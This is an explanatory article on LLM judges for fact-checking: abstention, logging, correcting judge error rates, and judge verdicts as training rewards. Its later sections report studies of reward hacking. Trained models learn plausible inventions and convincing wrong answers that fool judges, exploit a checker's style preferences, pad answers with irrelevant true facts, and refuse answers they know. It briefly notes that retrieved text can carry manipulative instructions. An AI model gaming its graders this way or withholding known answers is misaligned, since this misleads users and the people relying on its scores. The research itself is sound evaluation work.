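Sometimes no available source settles a claim. A judge that must answer "true" or "false" then has to guess, so operators should also let it answer "cannot verify".

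Access to search may make a model less willing to decline to answer. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 1,188 questions, half of which, such as who won the 2030 World Cup, had no definite answer. With search, the models' accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, but the share of unanswerable questions that they correctly declined to answer fell from 54.7% to 47.7%.

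The search results seem to explain much of this. Pages rarely state that something is unknown, and only 13% to 22% of the pages retrieved for unanswerable questions gave any sign that the answer was unknown. Models declined to answer about 90% of the time or more when they found only pages with such a sign, but less than 20% of the time when they found only pages that appeared to support an answer. These models were answering questions, not grading responses, and most date from 2024 or 2025, so the size of the effect may differ for current judges.

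Telling six of the models that they could decline raised correct refusals from 50.2% to 60.2% and lowered accuracy on answerable questions from 71.4% to 69.9%. Judges may still not use an option in the prompt, as happened when Shah and colleagues let them report conflicts between their sources.

The cost rule also shows when a judge should decline to give a verdict. Suppose a wrong verdict still costs $5 and a person can settle the claim for $1. If the judge's chance of error after its look-ups is above 20%, handing the claim to the person is cheaper on average than giving a verdict. An operator can build the same trade-off into a score by giving 1 point for a correct verdict, 0 for "cannot verify" and −4 for a wrong verdict. Answering then raises the judge's expected score only if its verdict is more than 80% likely to be correct.

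Three invented judges, each with 1,000 claims, show why plain accuracy is a poor measure:

| Judge | Correct | Wrong | Cannot verify | Correct, of all claims | Correct, of claims decided | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always decides | 850 | 150 | 0 | 85% | 85% | 250 |
| Declines when unsure | 760 | 40 | 200 | 76% | 95% | 600 |
| Declines almost always | 10 | 0 | 990 | 1% | 100% | 10 |

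The first judge looks best if "cannot verify" answers count as errors, but the third looks best if they are ignored. You et al. therefore recommend reporting both a judge's accuracy and the share of cases it decides.

The score does not show whether the judge had good reason to decline. Xie and colleagues measure this by scoring answerable and unanswerable questions separately. An operator testing a judge could include some claims whose evidence is available and others whose evidence is deliberately withheld, for instance by blocking access to the registry. "Cannot verify" is correct only for claims in the second group, and only if the judge cannot reliably settle them from memory.

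Xie and colleagues also divide the total cost of a test by the number of correct responses, including correct refusals. On average, search roughly doubled this cost per correct response. With o4-mini, accuracy on answerable questions stopped improving after about seven searches, while costs kept rising and correct refusals kept falling. An operator should therefore limit the number of searches and have the judge answer "cannot verify" if the evidence is still inconclusive at that limit.

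### What to record

Search results and databases change, so a verdict alone does not let anyone check later how the judge reached it. You and colleagues describe a tool-using judge as a sequence of actions and observations, each of which updates what the judge has to work with. A useful log follows the same sequence. For the claim that the Leaning Tower of Pisa has nine storeys, it might contain:

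| Record | Example |
|---|---|
| Original text and the claim as rewritten | the full response; "The Leaning Tower of Pisa has nine storeys" |
| Judge | exact model version, prompt and settings |
| First verdict | true, 70% confident |
| Reason for the search | confidence below 86% |
| Search | the exact query, search service, date and time |
| Evidence | page address, saved copy, and the passage that gives eight storeys |
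| Final verdict | false, 97% confident |

When a judge queries a registry or database, the log should contain the exact request, the system that received it and the full reply, including any error code. The log should also include failed and empty searches, because without them a reader cannot tell whether the judge found no evidence or never looked.

If the page a judge used is saved, an operator can rerun the judge on it to check whether it reads the page the same way, and repeat the search to check whether the evidence has changed. If the operator only repeats the whole process and gets a different verdict, the cause could be either the judge or the evidence. Recording the exact model version helps with reruns, but a company may change or withdraw a hosted model, so a person must be able to follow the record without rerunning the judge.

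A judge can reach a wrong verdict even when its log is complete. It may have checked the wrong claim or misread a good source, and retrieved text can mislead the judge or contain instructions meant to manipulate it. Reviewers should therefore compare the original sentence, the rewritten claim and the saved passage, at least for a sample of cases. Logs may also hold customers' messages or database records, so the operator has to decide who can read them and when to delete them.

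## How missed facts distort scores and training

Operators usually add up a judge's verdicts, for example to report how often a model invents packages or to choose between two models. The judge's misses and false alarms can cancel out in the total, but only by coincidence.

### From verdicts to an error rate

The errors a judge reports include the real ones it catches and the good responses it flags by mistake:

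observed error rate = true rate × recall + (1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate

Suppose a judge without registry access checks the packages that two models recommend and wrongly flags 3% of the real ones. Model A invents 10% of its packages, but the names are so plausible that the judge catches only 40% of them. Model B invents 6%, and the judge catches 80% of those.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
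| Packages that are invented | 10% | 6% |
| Invented packages caught, as a share of all packages | 4.0% | 4.8% |
| Real packages flagged, as a share of all packages | 2.7% | 2.8% |
| Observed error rate | 6.7% | 7.6% |

Model A invents packages more often but appears to be the better model. Testing more packages wouldn't correct this, because the observed rates would only get closer to 6.7% and 7.6%.

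The same judge can overstate one model's accuracy and understate another's. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show the accuracy level at which a judge switches from overstating to understating. For example, a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones overstates the accuracy of any model that is right less than 75% of the time and understates the accuracy of any model that is right more often.

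A judge's recall can easily differ between the models it grades. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that judges tend to overstate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same family.

### Correcting the score

An operator who knows the judge's recall and false-alarm rate can work backwards to the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (recall − false-alarm rate)

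Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues apply it to LLM judges. The operator first checks a sample against the real source. Suppose the operator looks up 500 of Model A's package names in the registry and finds that 50 are invented. The judge flagged 20 of those 50, so its recall is 40%, and it flagged about 3% of the 450 real names. The corrected rate is (0.067 − 0.03) ÷ (0.40 − 0.03), or 10%. For Model B, where the judge's recall is 80%, the same calculation gives 6%.

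Dividing by 0.37 magnifies sampling error, which can make the corrected figure imprecise. With 500 checked names, Model A's corrected rate has a standard error of about 2.7 percentage points, compared with about 1.3 points for a count of the invented names in the sample. For a judge this weak, the operator would do better to ignore its verdicts and use the count.

PPI++, a newer method, starts from the count and uses the judge only to adjust it:

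estimate = true rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate on all names − judge's rate on the sample)

Suppose 9% of the sampled names are invented, and the judge flags 6% of the sample but 6.7% of all names. The sample probably contains slightly too few invented names. With λ = 0.5, the estimate rises by half of the 0.7-point difference, to 9.35%. The method sets λ according to how informative the judge is, with a value close to zero for a useless judge.

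No correction can remove the need for look-ups. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) cites a proof that if a judge is no more accurate than the models it grades, correction can at most halve the number of answers someone must check against the truth. Corrections are therefore more useful for claims that take a person several minutes to verify than for package names, which an operator can simply look up.

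### Using one correction for two models

An operator who saves work by measuring the judge's recall once and using it for both models can still rank them in the wrong order. Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that the correction still works if the checked sample has a different share of wrong answers from the full test, provided the judge's recall and false-alarm rate are the same in both. In the package example, recall differs between the two models. If the operator assumes 60% for both, the corrected rates are 6.5% for Model A and 8.1% for Model B. The order is still wrong, and the gap has grown from 0.9 to 1.6 percentage points.

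Using a different recall figure for both models would not fix their order. The correction subtracts the same number from both observed rates and divides both results by the same number, so as long as recall is higher than the false-alarm rate, the model with the lower observed rate also has the lower corrected rate.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case of this problem. Mistral Large judged answers by two models to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions. Gemma 3 12B was in fact 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but most of the estimates put it behind:

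| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma 3, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| One correction for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Separate correction for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate for each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The difference between recall and the false-alarm rate was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but 0.09 for Gemma's, so the judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. PPI++ at least put the right model ahead, though it overestimated the lead.

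Fiedler recommends reporting this difference for each model and making weaker claims when it is small or varies between models. But a shared correction can still be unsafe when the difference is similar for both models. On maths questions, the two models were almost tied, and the differences were not statistically distinguishable. The raw verdicts still put Gemma behind by 4.6 points, and the shared correction widened the gap to 8.9 points.

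### Verdicts as training rewards

Developers also use judges' verdicts as rewards in reinforcement learning, the kind of training that produced TIR-Judge.

Suppose the judge from the package example gives a reward of 1 for each package it accepts and 0 for each one it flags. A real package earns 0.97 on average, a crude invention accepted 20% of the time earns 0.2, and a plausible one accepted 60% of the time earns 0.6. Training therefore favours the plausible invention over the crude one. If the model knows no suitable package and would earn 0.5 for admitting it, training favours the plausible invention over that admission too. As the inventions become more plausible, the judge's recall falls, so the observed error rate can drop while the true rate stays the same or rises.

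The argument above uses invented numbers, but experiments with maths problems show the same pattern. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answer school maths problems, judge its own answers, and train on its own preferences. An answer format that left little room for reasoning kept its accuracy low. The share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. In the one run of three that Zhou analysed in more detail, the share of wrong answers that the judge caught fell from 35% to 9%. A Llama judge that played no part in the training also caught fewer of the wrong answers, 43% instead of 52%.

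When Zhou instead rewarded answers for matching the known solution, accuracy rose by three percentage points and the judge did not become more lenient, so the judge's verdicts probably caused the problem.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tried 12 pairings of small models and judges on similar problems. The judges accepted more answers after training in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded this, but accuracy on new problems never rose by more than four percentage points. In one pairing, acceptance rose from 57% to 91% while accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. Stronger judges were harder to fool. Rewarding correct answers raised the larger model's accuracy by 5.4 points but did not clearly help the smaller one, so the judge may not be why the smaller model failed to improve.

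Imperfect rewards do not always make a model worse. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) found that the result depends on how the model behaves at the start. With one starting mix of correct answers and exploitable wrong ones, acceptance rose while correctness fell, but with another mix, both rose.

Zhou also found a remedy for maths problems. When the judge had to commit to its own answer before using the one it was grading, it accepted 1.2% of wrong answers instead of 71.9%. This works because the judge can solve most of the problems, so it would not help with a package the judge has no information about.

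### Rewards with and without retrieval

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, compare a judge's reward with rewards based on retrieved evidence. They trained two Qwen3 models on prompts from real conversations and saved up to ten web pages for each prompt in advance. They tested three rewards:

- An LLM judge rated the overall quality of the response from 0 to 10.
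- VeriScore, a claim-by-claim checker, compared each claim with passages from the saved pages and rewarded the share that they supported.
- The binary reward gave the whole response 1 if the retrieved passages contradicted nothing in it, and 0 otherwise.

These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter model. The last column gives its score on AlpacaEval, a test in which an LLM judge compares the quality of chat responses:

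| Training reward | Wrong claims in long answers | Wrong answers to short questions | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| LLM judge | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| Binary reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

Training with the judge's reward made long answers slightly less accurate, while both retrieval-based rewards made them much more accurate. The same happened with the 4-billion-parameter model, whose rate of wrong claims rose from 66.2% to 68.1% with the judge's reward and fell to 37.7% with the binary reward.

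The judge rated overall quality while the other two rewards measured only accuracy, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of retrieval. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the judge's rating by just 0.1. A judge without retrieval might have done better if instructed to rate only factual accuracy, but Chen, Asai and colleagues did not test this.

The form of the reward also mattered. In another version, the model that checked responses against the retrieved passages gave a rating from 0 to 10 instead of a binary verdict. The model in training learned to exploit the checking model's preference for certain styles, even though the checking model had the evidence.

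The binary reward mainly taught the model to leave out claims it was likely to get wrong. Its biographies fell from an average of 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, it learned to answer "I don't know" 55% of the time. When it had to answer every question, its accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 20.2% before training, so it had learned almost no new facts. With a weaker penalty for drifting from the original model, the reward also made responses brief and uninformative.

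A made-up claim about an obscure person can also earn the full binary reward if no retrieved passage contradicts it. The final test counted unsupported claims as wrong, so the improvement cannot come only from claims that no page mentioned.

### Correct but irrelevant facts

A model can also earn a high reward from VeriScore by adding true statements that do not answer the question. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that was asked who Leon Wildes was. The model replied that he was an immigration attorney, said it had few details about him, and then listed correct facts about immigration law.

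To discourage such answers, they combined three measures:

reward = F ÷ (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × B

T is the number of claims in the response, and F is the number that search results support. B is 1 if an LLM judge prefers the response to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set the importance of detail and relevance. Even without the second term, the reward favours longer answers, since a response with ten claims, all supported, scores 10/11, or 0.91, while a response with a single supported claim scores 0.5.

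They trained Llama 3.1 8B with different combinations and tested it on six sets of questions that call for long answers. The last column shows how often another judge preferred the trained model's response to the original model's:

| Reward for | Claims supported | Supported claims per response | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Accuracy only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
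| Accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

The combination with the best accuracy and the most detail produced the least popular responses. Adding the judge's opinion on relevance restored quality with little loss of accuracy. In this setup, the judge assesses only relevance, and the facts are checked using search.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues also argue that an LLM judge alone is an inadequate reward for factual accuracy, because judges hallucinate too. They did not train a model with such a reward, so their results do not test this claim. They used VeriScore for both training and testing, although with different underlying models, and did not have people check the results.

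In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce this method and four others. Using about a tenth of the original training, they raised the share of supported claims in biographies only from 35.8% to 36.9%, and the number of supported claims per response fell from 12.1 to 10.9. Because the training was so much shorter, this result does not refute the original one. But irrelevant facts were still a problem, and 36% of the biographies contained true but irrelevant claims.

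Amatya and colleagues also trained the same base model with each of the five methods and tested the resulting models on the same questions. None of the methods made the model significantly more accurate overall. The five did not include the binary reward, whose large gains still need an independent test. When they removed irrelevant claims from the scores, the share of supported claims fell by 4 to 15 percentage points for every method that gave long answers. Gains on tests that count irrelevant claims can therefore overstate how much the answers have improved.

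One possible improvement is to decide in advance what a good answer should cover. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) proposes a reward that combines a check against evidence with a list of key points written for each question, so that adding unrelated facts does not increase the reward.

### What a judge's mistakes teach

If a judge rewards a false answer during training, the model might learn just that one error, or it might become less accurate in general. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) studied this in 814 training runs with two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters. The models answered short factual questions from memory and received a reward of 1 for an answer the grader accepted, 0 for one it rejected, and 0.5 for "I don't know".

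The models memorised the false answers that a judge rewarded, but this had little effect on other questions. On the training questions, a judge accepted its own student's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions, the difference was only three points. A lenient judge did more harm by never training its students to say "I don't know". Llama 3.1 8B gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions after training with a lenient judge, and 11 after training with an answer key.

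This suggests that rewarding a model for one invented package would not by itself teach it to invent others, but rewarding it for many guesses could teach it to keep guessing. Yue and Vance did not test package names or long answers, and they used a penalty that kept the models close to their original behaviour.

Correct verdicts taught the models few new facts either. On new questions, training with a grader that knew the answers corrected only about one answer in a hundred beyond what a model could learn from its own answers. Such a grader still helps a model learn when to answer, as the results with the binary reward also show.

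Strict judges caused a different problem by teaching a model to withhold answers it knew. Yue and Vance raised one judge's threshold until it accepted only 35% of the original model's answers. The judge then rejected Rome as the capital of the Roman Republic, although it gave the answer a 96% chance of being correct. It rejected 11 of the 12 correct answers about capitals of former states in the training set. After training, Llama answered "I don't know" for 98% of the former states' capitals it had known, none of which had appeared in training. It still knew most of them. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right answer for 94% of the capitals it had refused to name.

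To check the cause, they set the verdicts on those 12 answers by hand and changed nothing else. With a grader that accepted as many answers as the answer key did, Llama refused 5% of the former capitals when the 12 answers were accepted and 90% when they were rejected. The problem did not show up in overall accuracy or the overall refusal rate.

An answer key that is too narrow can cause similar damage. On one set of questions, the key rejected more than a third of the right answers because their wording did not match. After training with this key, Llama refused 70% of new questions, and in four of the six runs with the other model, it ended up answering "I don't know" to everything. A package checker that wrongly flagged correct imports such as `cv2` as made up might also teach a model to avoid them, though nobody in these studies tested this.

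Yue and Vance therefore recommend that developers count a judge's false rejections by question type before training and the model's refusals by question type afterwards. For short questions, they also found a method that needs no judge. They sampled 32 answers to each question from the untrained model and rewarded the most common answer if at least 20 samples agreed, or "I don't know" if they did not. On average, this worked about as well as the answer key, and the models kept about nine in ten of the former capitals they had known. The method fails if a model is consistently wrong, so developers still need some checked answers to decide how much agreement to require.
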